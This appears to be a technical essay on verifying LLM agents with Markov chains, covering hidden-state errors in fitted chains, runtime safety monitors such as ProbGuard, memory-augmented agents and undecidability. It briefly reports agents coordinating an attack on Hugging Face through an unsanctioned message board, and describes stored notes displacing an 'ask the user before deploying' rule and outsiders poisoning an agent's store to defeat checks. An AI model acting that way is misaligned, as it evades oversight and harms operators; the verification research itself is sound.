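The prediction for 20 steps is nearly right because the engineer fitted the chain to runs of that length. At 200 steps, it is wrong by a factor of more than 200. By then, nearly all runs with the flag have failed, and most of the others are still going. The actual failure rate among surviving runs falls from about 5% at the first step to 1.2% at step 21 and eventually to 0.1%, while the chain's rate stays at 3.1%. The unbounded property "fails eventually" has probability 1 in both columns, so the error here is in the bounded property.

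The planning and acting states also had different failure rates, but the agent kept switching between them. Here each run keeps its flag to the end, so the different failure rates don't average out within a run.

Fitting the chain to longer runs shifts the error to shorter ones instead of removing it. With runs of up to 200 steps, the estimated rate falls to 0.0062, and the predicted probability of surviving 20 steps rises to 0.88, which is much too high.

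Someone who knows about the flag can easily repair the model by using a chain with two working states, one for each kind of run, and a random choice between them at the start. Like the chain that picks one of two coins, this chain is exact even if both states carry the same label. It is harder to discover from the recorded runs that the second state is necessary.

### How agent studies choose their states

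*ProbGuard* defines each state by the values of yes-or-no predicates that experts choose, so n predicates give up to 2^n states. The experts also exclude impossible transitions, such as one from a collision to a successful arrival. The program adds 1 to every other transition count, so that a possible transition that never occurred in the recorded runs still gets a positive probability.

Its paper also proves that, with enough recorded runs, the learned chain's probability for the safety property lies within a chosen error of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. The theorem assumes that some Markov chain over the same predicates describes the agent, and the true probability is the one in that chain. In the hidden-flag example, no such chain exists. More runs of 20 steps would bring the estimate closer and closer to 0.0314 but would not improve the prediction for 200 steps.

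The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of visits needed to each state grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities affect the result. In *ProbGuard*'s driving scenarios this factor is 10^7 to 10^8, so any useful accuracy would require more than 10^14 visits per state. For driving, the paper therefore uses a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It used 30 runs per scenario, deliberately far fewer than certification would require.

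That was enough for the monitor to give useful warnings. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, it warned of traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance. In household tasks, it added a warning to the agent's prompt whenever the predicted risk was too high. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and retained 80% of the tasks that the agent completed without the monitor. Verification requires accurate probabilities, but a monitor can be useful without them if its warnings tend to come at the right moments.

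*ProbGuard* adds memory for one traffic rule, which requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. The predicates for the light and the car's speed don't show how long the car has been waiting, so the program adds a countdown with 101 waiting states, plus one state for "no deadline pending" and one for "violated". The countdown tracks the deadline exactly, but the program combines it with a chain that was learned without the countdown, so the predicted chance that the car starts moving is the same after nine seconds of waiting as after one.

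In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the experts' rules with a decision tree learned from recorded runs. At each tool call, the software stores a snapshot of variables the developer has selected, such as the number of files written so far. The tree splits the snapshots with simple conditions, and each of its leaves becomes a state. The learning algorithm picks the conditions that most reduce uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. For example, suppose 50 of 100 snapshots precede a read and the other 50 precede a write. A condition that splits them into one group with 40 reads and 10 writes and another with 10 reads and 40 writes reduces the uncertainty about the next call from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

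This criterion considers only the next tool call. If runs with and without the hidden flag call the same tools, splitting on the flag gains nothing, so the tree would merge the two kinds of run even if every snapshot recorded the flag.

Koohestani and colleagues intend to correct such mistakes by refinement. The model checker would produce an example of how a property can fail, and if no recorded run supported that sequence of steps, the software would split the state responsible. They haven't yet implemented this for probabilistic models. They tested the first tree on 1,000 normal runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 runs with injected anomalies. It detected runs with unusual lengths and unusual proportions of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the proportions. They attribute these false alarms to states that cover too many situations. A proportion depends on counts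 over the whole run, but a condition such as "at least one file written" keeps only one bit of that information.

The resulting model is an MDP that leaves the choice of tool open, which makes its bounds more robust than those of a fitted chain. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of choosing tools, including those that depend on the entire history. Hidden memory therefore can't invalidate the bounds if it affects only the agent's choice of tool, but it can if it changes what happens after a call. However, the prototype computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, which both describe the best case. If the lowest probability of failure is high, that is a good reason for a warning, but showing that an agent is safe would require the highest probability of failure.

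Koohestani and colleagues also treat transitions absent from the recorded runs as impossible. A transition with probability 0.001 has a 74% chance of not occurring in 300 visits to its starting state, and the model would then give it probability zero.

*ATLAS* (2026) uses language models to group similar actions and observations into broader categories, then learns a probabilistic automaton from runs labeled with those categories. All of these methods group contexts that look alike or lead to similar next calls. Lumpability depends on where the contexts eventually lead, so it needs a separate test.

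### Two tests for a fitted chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a pipeline called TraceToChain that includes such tests. It describes each recorded step by features such as the tool used, the error code and whether the step is a retry, then groups similar steps into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state, and runs end in one of two further states, success or failure. The pipeline estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions and adds 1 to each count, as *ProbGuard* does.

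Adding 1 can greatly change the estimated probability of rare failures. If there are five clusters and the agent visited one of them 30 times without failing, the estimated probability of failure per visit to that cluster is 1/37, or 2.7%. Over 100 visits, this gives a 94% chance of failure. Koohestani and colleagues' method would estimate 0 from the same data.

The first of the two tests checks the order of the chain by comparing it with a second-order chain, which also uses the previous state. A second-order chain always fits the data at least as well, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k₁ and k₂ their numbers of free parameters. The test accepts the first-order chain if

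2·(k₂ − k₁) − 2·(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) > 0.

With five clusters, the first-order chain has 30 free parameters and the second-order chain has 150. The second-order chain is preferred only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 120.

The second test compares the first-passage times of successful runs with those the chain predicts for such runs. A first-passage time is the number of steps until a run first reaches success. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the test rejects the chain if a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

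Simulated data show why both tests are necessary. On 30 collections of runs from a first-order chain, the combined procedure accepted the fitted chain every time. On 15 collections from a second-order chain, the first-passage test rejected none of the fitted first-order chains, while the order test rejected all 15. A first-order chain can reproduce the times at which runs succeed while getting the sequence of steps wrong. Such a chain may be acceptable for predicting success within a step budget, but it could be misleading about whether runs follow a rule such as "never commit code before testing it".

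*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also fitted chains to 200 runs for each of seven agent frameworks and compared the predictions with another 200 runs. These runs were also simulated, using Markov chains with some noise added to the features. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053, which shows that the pipeline can recover a chain from data that a chain produced. We still don't know whether real agents behave like such chains, because the paper leaves SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software projects) and τ-bench (serving customers using tools) for later work.

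### Which test would detect the flag?

The order test would not detect the hidden flag. With a single working state, the state before a working step is always "working", so the second-order chain makes the same predictions as the first-order one. If the working steps instead have several labels, each equally common with and without the flag, the previous label gives no information about the flag. The extra parameters then don't improve the fit, so the test accepts the first-order chain. The test could detect the flag only if the flag changed the visible steps, for instance by causing more retries.

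The first-passage test has no data in this example because no run succeeds. Suppose that every run also has a 5% chance of success at each step. A one-state chain fitted to complete runs then has a failure rate of 2.6% per step and correctly predicts that 66% of runs succeed. The largest gap between the predicted and actual distributions of success times is about 0.07. A gap of that size needs roughly 400 successful runs to be statistically significant, but a test set of 200 runs would contain only about 130.

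The chain would therefore probably pass both tests. Its predicted probability of success within a given number of steps would be off by at most 0.045, which is less than the largest error in the paper's validation. But it would be much less accurate for longer tasks. If the chance of success per step fell from 5% to 0.5%, the chain would predict that 16% of runs succeed, when 44% actually would.

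Two simpler checks work better in this case. The first compares failure rates early and late in a run. In the original example, the rate falls from 4.6% per step over the first five steps to 1.5% over steps 16 to 20, and 200 runs would normally be enough to detect the difference. The second check lets some runs continue longer. The chain predicts that 4% of runs survive 100 steps, but 45% do, so about a dozen long runs would expose the error.

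Neither check identifies why the failure rate falls. It would fall in the same way if there were no flag and every run became safer with time. The two explanations predict the same behavior for any single run, but if the flag is the cause, repeated runs that share the same stored flag would tend to fail together.

### Conversations with more than one turn of memory

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, provide evidence on how much real conversations depend on more than their current state. They studied hallucination (giving false answers), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and refusal to answer. For each behaviour, they modelled a conversation as a chain with two states, one where the model's latest answer showed the behaviour and one where it didn't.

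Their main measure is the trace of the transition table, which is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. It equals 1 if the latest answer does not influence the next. They simulated conversations from six datasets with three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) and found a mean trace of 1.31. Refusal was the most persistent, with traces of nearly 1.6, while hallucination had traces of about 1.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

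A trace above 1 is compatible with a two-state Markov chain. To look for longer memory, Simhi and colleagues compared conversations where the behaviour occurred in all of the last k turns with those where it occurred in all but the earliest. In a first-order chain, that earliest turn would not change the probability of the behaviour in the next turn when k is 2 or 3. They found that the turns two and three back had positive effects, but much smaller ones than the latest turn.

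The model's memory may not be the only reason for this persistence. Neighbouring questions were chosen to be similar, so a run of refusals may simply mean that the conversation has reached a sensitive topic. The topic then acts much like the hidden flag. Shuffling the questions largely removed the persistence, which fits either explanation. A more direct test on Llama 3.1 kept the question fixed and varied the state before it. The two probabilities of staying in the same state then added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, where 1 would mean that the previous state had no effect. Previous answers do seem to influence the model, but the selected questions differ too much from the full set to show how much of the original effect this explains.

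Labelling errors could also contribute. Simhi and colleagues identified the behaviours by matching phrases, and a manual check found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong. Such errors can make a first-order chain appear to have a longer memory, because an earlier label gives evidence about whether the latest one is correct. For example, suppose a symmetric two-state chain keeps its state with probability 0.8 and 6.5% of the labels are wrong at random. For a given latest label, the label two turns back then changes the probability of the next label by about 0.08, although the chain itself has no such dependence.

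Under all three explanations, the latest label is an incomplete state, so the consequence for a verifier is the same. If a behaviour becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, a two-state chain also underestimates how often it will persist for many turns.

### Different predictions for the same market

Even a complete description of the environment may not be a complete state for the language model. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) tested this with a simulated limit order book, which lists all outstanding offers to buy or sell at each price. Their smallest version has 756 possible states, and in each state all valid events, such as a new order or a cancellation, are equally likely. The current book therefore contains everything relevant to the market's future.

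Researchers trained transformers with 86 million parameters to generate sequences of events that lead from one order book to another. Between 95.5% and 99.4% of the generated sequences obeyed the market's rules and reached the target book. But the models' predictions also depended on how the market had arrived at its current book. In one example, two histories led to the same book, but each resulting prediction had a total variation distance of 0.385 from the average of the two, so the predictions were about 0.77 apart. The model gave a particular buy order a probability of 0.278 after one history and 0.002 after the other.

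That pair is an extreme case. Across many books and histories, the average distance between a prediction and the mean prediction for the same book was 0.06 to 0.07 for models trained on random sequences of events, and 0.33 for a model trained only on the shortest routes between books. For predictions of the next three events together, the averages rose to between 0.16 and 0.59. The training data isn't at fault, because a table of how often each event followed each book in the same data gave almost perfect predictions.

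The models trained on random sequences also did well on a test of whether their internal vectors encode the current book. So they encode the correct state, but their output also depends on other things, a possibility the belief-state experiments couldn't rule out.

A chain with 756 states represents this market exactly, but it only approximates a transformer that has learned to imitate it. An engineer who builds an agent's states from facts about its task faces the same problem, because the agent may react to how those facts came about. Chen and Glasserman repeated the experiment with markets of 8,281 and 41,553 states and two to three times as much training data. For the models trained on random sequences, the average distance for the next event rose to between 0.08 and 0.12.

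## Agents with external memory

The exact Markov chain of a model with a fixed context window has a finite number of states, though far too many to list. But an agent's state also includes its notes, and if their length is unlimited, the number of states is infinite.

### The full state of an agent with a store

*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model with a context window, an external memory, a retrieval function that finds blocks of stored text, and a policy that decides which blocks to fetch into the window, keep there or remove. The agent's state at any moment consists of the contents of the window, the contents of the memory and a small amount of control information. The weights, the retrieval function and the policy stay fixed during a run, so they belong to the transition rules. For an agent with tools, the state also includes the rest of the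 environment.

Let C be the text in the window, E the contents of the store and W the rest of the environment. A step that uses the store then works as follows:

1. The model writes a query q, based on C.
2. The retriever compares q with the records in E and returns the best matches, φ(q, E).
3. The software adds these to the window, removing older text if necessary. Call the result C′.
4. The model draws its next output from a distribution that depends only on C′.
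5. The software carries out the output, which may change E or W.

The store therefore affects the next output only through the retrieved text, so two stores that return the same text for q give the same next-output probabilities. But the retrieved text depends on the whole store, because whether a record is the best match depends on all the others. Chen and Liu define the block an agent needs as the one in memory that most reduces uncertainty about the next token.

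Suppose an agent searches its memory for "how to deploy" and retrieves only the best match. Its memory contains the note "ask the user before deploying", which has a similarity score of 0.81. The agent later saves a second note, with a score of 0.84, about where to find the deployment script. The same query now retrieves the second note instead of the first, so the agent may deploy without asking, even though the first note is still on disk.

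Merging two stores into one state is exact only if both return the same text for every query the agent could still make, including after later additions and deletions. Two stores that differ only in the second-best match for a query behave identically until something deletes the best match. The state must also include any records the retriever keeps about its own use. Some agents delete notes they have rarely retrieved recently, so their future behaviour depends on the retrieval counts.

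Retrieved text also influences what the agent looks up next. Chen and Liu quantify this influence as the share of requests that change when the agent manages its window differently. They guess from the structure of the tasks that this share is at most 5% for multi-step mathematics and 20% to 50% for open-ended dialogue. They tested their theory on synthetic sequences of requests, without a language model.

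A 1 MiB notes file has 2^8,388,608 possible contents, or about 10^2,525,223. A window of a million tokens can hold 10^5,301,030 different strings. An agent with both has about 10^7,826,253 possible states, the product of the two numbers. Each additional byte in the file multiplies the number of states by 256.

### A fixed model with unlimited storage

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, then follows a fixed table to write a symbol there, move one cell left or right and change its internal state. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape.

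Schuurmans (2023) notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model with a bounded context is only a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. He then shows that such a model can simulate a 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine when it is given a memory that stores values under names.

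Each internal state corresponds to a stored prompt, and each tape cell to a memory entry named by the cell's number. The software repeatedly fetches the current prompt, inserts the symbol from the current cell and sends the text to the model. It then carries out the instructions in the model's output, such as "write 0 in the current cell, move right, continue with prompt B". The software does only simple text matching, substitution and counting, so the model has to supply the machine's logic.

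Two symbols and 15 states give 30 combinations, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent each one to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B under greedy decoding and confirmed that every output was correct. By induction, the simulation is correct for runs of any length, provided the memory is unlimited and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

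A table with 29 rows therefore describes everything this model does. But the whole system can carry out any computation, and its memory has infinitely many possible contents, so a complete finite description of a language model doesn't provide a finite description of the agent built around it.

Schuurmans acknowledges that the model's behaviour was brittle. Some other language models failed, the prompts had to be terse, and he couldn't get reliable outputs for "if, then, else" instructions. Cui, Wei and He also note in *Position* (2026) that his proof rests on observed outputs and doesn't explain how a transformer produces them.

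The universality result also depends on how the agent retrieves its notes. Chen and Liu restate it for an agent that can fetch a block by its exact address, which they distinguish from searching by similarity. An agent that can open a file by name meets this condition, but one that finds notes only by similarity may get the wrong tape cell.

### A second construction and an experiment

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a transformer with fixed-precision arithmetic can't do without an external store, even if it can read inputs of any length. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, and no fixed transformer of this kind can get every one right, even if it writes out its reasoning. This is because its encoding of positions eventually repeats and very small attention weights are rounded to zero.

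A weaker obstacle remains with unlimited precision. Changing one earlier token changes the final scores by at most on the order of (ln n)^(L−1)/n, for n tokens and L layers. This effect shrinks to zero as the input grows, but changing a single digit can still change the correct answer. A fixed transformer therefore can't score the correct answer above the alternatives by a fixed margin on every such problem.

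For every Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that gives the same output whenever the machine halts. The agent consists of a memory, two transformers and some simple tools. The decision transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If the run continues, a tool passes the relevant part of the memory to the execution transformer, which computes the next step, and another tool writes the result back. If the machine halts after t steps, the agent makes at most t + 1 decisions. The tools are the same for all machines and run in time proportional to the length of their input.

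Two of the assumptions are generous. The decision transformer reads the entire memory, so its input can grow without limit, whereas a deployed model has a fixed context window. Tools are also allowed to run in linear time, so a tool could carry out a step of a universal Turing machine by itself. In the construction, the execution transformer carries out the step, but the definition doesn't require this.

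Qiao and colleagues also compared single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operations. The single model could reason in writing but had to answer in one response. In the agent, one call to the model chose the next operation, a second computed it, and the software replaced that part of the expression with the result. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, its accuracy was sometimes lower, because each additional call is another opportunity for error.

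For GLM-4.5-Air, overall accuracy rose from 72.92% to 83.38%. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while format errors, including truncated outputs, rose from 11 to 90. The experiment shows that a store and small steps help with moderately long calculations. However, the system still fails on about one in six expressions of at most 30 operations, so it is far from the error-free agent in the theorem.

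### Will the agent ever write X?

No general method can determine whether an agent with unlimited external memory will ever write X. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

Suppose a program H could correctly decide whether any program halts on any given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. If D receives its own text, it halts exactly when H's output is that it doesn't. So H gives a wrong answer about D, and no such H can exist.

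This result also applies to Schuurmans's language model agent. The model outputs the halt instruction in only one of the 29 cases, exactly when the simulated machine stops. We can write any program and its input into the agent's store in the form that the universal machine requires. A checker that could tell whether the agent will ever output the halt instruction could therefore tell whether the program halts, and no checker can do that for every program and input.

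The model, prompts and surrounding software are fully known and the same for every program, and only the initial contents of the store vary. The problem is therefore undecidable even for this one agent.

If the agent ever writes X, we can find out by running it long enough, but if it never does, we may never be sure. It also follows that no program can take an arbitrary initial store and always return a finite chain with exactly the same output as the agent, because a model checker could use that chain to determine whether the agent ever writes X.

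The agent is still a Markov chain, but one with infinitely many states, and the algorithms described so far need a finite list.

The proof requires the agent to behave deterministically. Greedy decoding ensures this, and so does top-p sampling if the correct token always has a probability of at least p. Under plain sampling, an agent that ran forever would eventually write any given short text, whatever its store contained, as would the exact chain over contexts. It is then more useful to ask how likely the agent is to write the text before it stops or within a given number of steps.

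### Finite disks and ordinary agents

One reply is that real storage is finite, so whether the agent ever writes X is decidable in principle. Like a model under greedy decoding, a deterministic agent with finitely many states must eventually stop or enter a loop. A checker could run the agent until one of these happens and see whether it has written X.

But this may take as many steps as there are states. Even 100 bits, which hold about 12 characters of text, have 1.3 × 10^30 possible values. At a million steps per second, going through all of them would take 4 × 10^16 years. Some methods can exploit regularities in a particular system, but the general problem for machines with limited storage is PSPACE-complete. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

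The limit on storage can also change. An operator may add a disk, and an agent with access to a cloud account may be able to rent more space. A result computed for one storage size can't be applied to a larger one without a separate argument that the extra space doesn't matter.

So the reply removes the undecidability but leaves exhaustive checking just as impractical.

Another reply, which is largely right, is that we can infer little about a typical agent from a worst-case construction. Undecidability means that no single method works for all agents. The same is true of ordinary computer programs, yet engineers prove many of them correct. For example, if the software around an agent deletes X from every output, we can prove, without considering the agent's notes, that it can't publish X. The error rates that Qiao and colleagues reported also suggest that a typical agent would make a mistake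 long before it completed an elaborate simulation.

This reply has two weak points. First, a coding agent doesn't have to simulate a computer, because it already has one. Cui and colleagues observe that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the whole system is universal regardless of the model. The agent can write a program and start it, and whether that program ever produces X is an ordinary case of the undecidable problem. The model only has to write the program correctly once, instead of getting every step of a simulation right.

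Second, someone who wants the check to fail may supply the contents of the store. If outsiders can add documents that the agent later reads, the starting conditions may be far from typical. A verifier then needs either an argument that covers all possible contents or a restriction on who can write to the store.

The universality results therefore leave open whether a given agent can be verified, but they mean that a verifier has to rely on something specific about the agent, such as a filter on its output or a limit on what its notes can influence.

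### Scratchpads inside and outside the window

Many models write intermediate reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer. A scratchpad inside the context window adds no states to the exact chain, which already has a state for every string that fits in the window. It can still greatly change what the model computes, because the reasoning leads the chain through different states on the way to the answer.

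A scratchpad file adds states to the model, because two runs with the same text in the context window can have different files. It adds none if the software includes the whole file in every prompt, since the window then determines what the file contains. But such a file can't hold more than the window does.

Cui and colleagues keep the model fixed and compare methods of managing its context when text no longer fits in the context window. They criticise many proofs that transformers are Turing complete because those proofs let the window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such proofs describe a family of models, one for each input length, whereas a developer deploys a single model.

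Several coding agents summarise the text whenever the window is full and then continue with the summary. Such a system needs only a constant amount of memory, however long the input is. By a standard theorem, it can therefore recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it can't check whether the two halves of a text are identical for inputs of every length because, as with copying, the number of possible first halves eventually exceeds the number of states.

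Another method keeps the whole text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the first N tokens, and the software adds the model's next token to the end of the queue and removes the token at the front. Text outside the window stays in the queue and moves forward until the model reads it. Cui and colleagues prove that with this method, a fixed transformer with a window of only two tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can compute using tape proportional to the length of its input.

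For any one prompt, a finite Markov chain can represent this agent, because the queue never grows. A queue of n tokens from a vocabulary of size T has T^n possible contents. Longer prompts need more states, so no single finite chain covers all prompts. If the model can add two tokens for each one that the software removes, the queue can grow, and the system can be computationally universal.

| Where text goes when the window is full | Memory available | Exact finite chain |
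|---|---|---|
| The software drops it | the window | one for all prompts |
| The software replaces it with a summary in the window | the window | one for all inputs, read piece by piece |
| It waits in a queue of constant length | proportional to the prompt | a different one for each prompt length |
| The agent saves it in files without a size limit | unlimited | none in general |

For the summary method, the table counts the agent's unread input as part of the environment. The last row also changes if the store has a fixed size.

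### Persistent memory and repeated trials

If files persist between sessions, the process continues after a task ends. The next session starts with the files the last one left, and its chance of success may depend on them. Reliability is usually measured by running an agent several times and treating the runs as independent, but runs may not be independent if files carry over between them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* states this assumption explicitly. If every run succeeds with probability R and the runs are independent, the probability that k runs all succeed is R^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − R)^k. Now suppose that all k runs share a hidden condition, such as the contents of a notes file, and that they are independent once we know this condition. Let p be the success rate under the condition, so that R is the average of p. Then

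probability that all k succeed = average of p^k ≥ R^k,

and

probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k.

Both inequalities hold because p^k and (1 − p)^k are convex in p, so the average of each function is at least its value at the average p. When k ≥ 2, equality holds only if p is the same under every condition.

For example, suppose the notes are equally likely to be good, with a success rate of 0.9, or bad, with a success rate of 0.5. The average is 0.7. Three independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The correct value is

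(0.9³ + 0.5³)/2 = (0.729 + 0.125)/2 = 0.427.

The independent calculation underestimates both the probability that all three runs succeed and the probability that all three fail. It gives 0.3³ = 0.027 for three failures, while the correct value is (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.063. If the runs are three attempts at an important task, the risk that none of them works is more than twice the calculated risk.

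| Event | Calculated as independent | With shared notes |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes in three runs | 0.343 | 0.427 |
| At least one success in three runs | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Ten successes in ten runs | 0.028 | 0.175 |

Each run's result is also evidence about the notes. The next run succeeds with probability 0.53/0.70, or about 0.76, after one success and 0.57 after one failure.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes testing for dependence between runs by subtracting R^k from the observed share of unbroken successes. A large positive difference suggests that the runs share some condition, but it doesn't identify which one, since task difficulty would have the same effect as the notes.

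The inequality assumes that the shared condition stays the same over all k runs. If the agent learns from its runs, the difference can be negative. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.5, but after a failure it saves a correction that raises the next run's probability to 0.9. Two runs then both succeed with probability 0.25. The second run succeeds with an overall probability of 0.7, so the average over both runs is 0.6, and treating the runs as independent would give 0.36. In another agent, the effects of a shared condition and of learning could cancel, so a small difference doesn't prove that runs are independent.

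A tester can keep earlier runs from affecting later ones by restoring the same copy of the store before every run. The measured success rate then applies to that copy. To predict how the agent will perform after months of use, the tester also needs to know what the store is likely to contain by then.

### How stored experience changes later behaviour

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly an agent's past runs affect its later ones. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned the path of a car, and the third identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the software searched the agent's whole memory for the most similar earlier tasks and put one to four of them into the prompt, along with what the agent had done. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

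Agents of the same type started with the same 100 or 180 examples, worked through the same 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and differed only in their rule for saving new runs. The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Every run | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
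| Runs that a language model approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Runs that agree with the known answer | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

With the same model and tasks, the hospital agent's success rate ranged from 13% to 39%, depending on what it saved. The effect on the network agent was small. The last row is a simulation of careful human review, and a deployed agent usually has no list of correct answers to compare against.

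Xiong and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call experience following, meaning that the more closely a retrieved task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more direct test with the driving agent, they kept the retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent had saved every run, or every run that a language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version over time. Errors in the store led to new errors, which the agent also saved.

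Deleting records from an agent's memory can help or hurt, depending on the evaluator. One rule removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when the evaluator had the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when the evaluator was a language model.

These results mean that the transition probabilities of an agent with persistent memory can change while its weights stay the same. A Markov chain fitted to the first few hundred tasks may be wrong for later ones, even if the tasks are similar. A new rule for saving notes therefore changes the system under test, so a verifier needs new measurements.

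The relevant memory store may not belong to the agent being tested. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which republishes an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face through a shared, unsanctioned message board. Part of the state that governed each agent's actions was therefore in messages written by the others.

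## Agents designed to carry a bounded state

Some agents rewrite a short memory at each step and discard everything else. Developers design them this way mainly because long prompts are expensive and models often use them poorly, but the design also limits the agent's state, and an exact finite Markov chain requires a limited state.

### One update cycle

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, gave a language model a memory of 1,024 tokens for answering questions about long documents. The software splits the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens and repeats three steps for each chunk:

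1. The software builds a prompt from the question, the current memory and the next chunk.
2. The model writes a new memory.
3. The software replaces the old memory with the new one and discards the chunk.

After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the memory. Every prompt fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens, and a document of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 updates.

In one example, the model had to find where in New York City the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk didn't mention the film, but it described a production team in New York, which the model noted in case it mattered. The second chunk contained nothing relevant, so the model kept the note as it was. The third named the director and gave her location as Greenwich Village. The model added both facts and kept them unchanged in later updates.

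Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on documents of up to 60,000 tokens. They based the reward only on the final answer and applied it to every memory update in the run. They then tested the model on questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, which were hidden among up to 6,400 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 14 billion parameters.

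| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory (MemAgent) | 80.47 | 81.25 | 75.78 | 71.09 |
| Whole document in a million-token window | 60.16 | 50.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Search for the eight best-matching articles | 78.12 | 76.56 | 74.22 | 64.84 |

There were only 128 questions, so the decline from 80.47% to 71.09% amounts to 12 questions. The model in the second row dates from early 2025, so its collapse is weak evidence about current models with long context windows.

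When Yu and colleagues increased the memory to 4,096 tokens and shortened the chunks to match, the average score on a second set of questions fell slightly, from 51.0 to 48.5.

A memory this small can be enough because every prompt includes the question, so the agent can ignore most of what it reads. If the question came only after the document, a limit like the copying bound would apply.

### Overwriting in agents that search

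*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that looks up information. At each turn, the model writes an internal state that combines what it has learned with its plans, and then writes a search query. The software adds the search result. At the next turn, the model merges the state, query and result into a new internal state, and the software deletes the old texts. Only the instructions and the original questions stay in the prompt throughout.

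A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on tasks of two questions and tested on tasks of up to 16. On the 16-question tasks, it answered an average of 1.97 questions correctly, while a model twice its size that kept its full history answered 0.567. The smaller model's longest prompts averaged about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. Both scores are low, perhaps partly because the software allowed only 20 turns for all 16 questions.

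The larger model had no training on this task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. Tests of untrained models are more informative. When the software discarded the history, an untrained 7B model's score on 16 questions rose from 0.165 to 0.396, but the same change lowered GPT-4o's score in a simulated web shop from 25.48 to 13.82. An agent that Zhou and colleagues trained for the shop scored 70.87 with a bounded memory. Overwriting thus seems to work well if the model has learned to do it, but it can lower scores otherwise.

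Their software also gives the model the number of remaining turns, because the model can no longer compute it from the history. This number is therefore part of the state.

*IterResearch* (2025) explicitly aims for the Markov property. The agent's state consists of the question, a report that the agent keeps revising, and the latest action with the tool's response. The next state depends only on this state and the next response. However, the paper's definition treats a tool's response as a function of the action alone. This is roughly true when an agent searches a fixed archive, but a coding agent's tool responses also depend on its files, so its state must include them.

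### Bounded but too large to list

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a memory of 1,000 tokens has

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

possible contents. This is far fewer than for a full context of a million tokens, but a model checker still can't list them.

The memory is only part of the state, because its next content also depends on the next chunk. The state must also include the document and the current position in it, or some other description of what the agent may read next.

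For one question and one document, the chain can be very small. Under greedy decoding, an agent that reads 3.5 million tokens goes through 700 updates, each with one possible result. But listing these results amounts to running the agent once, and the list gives no information about other documents.

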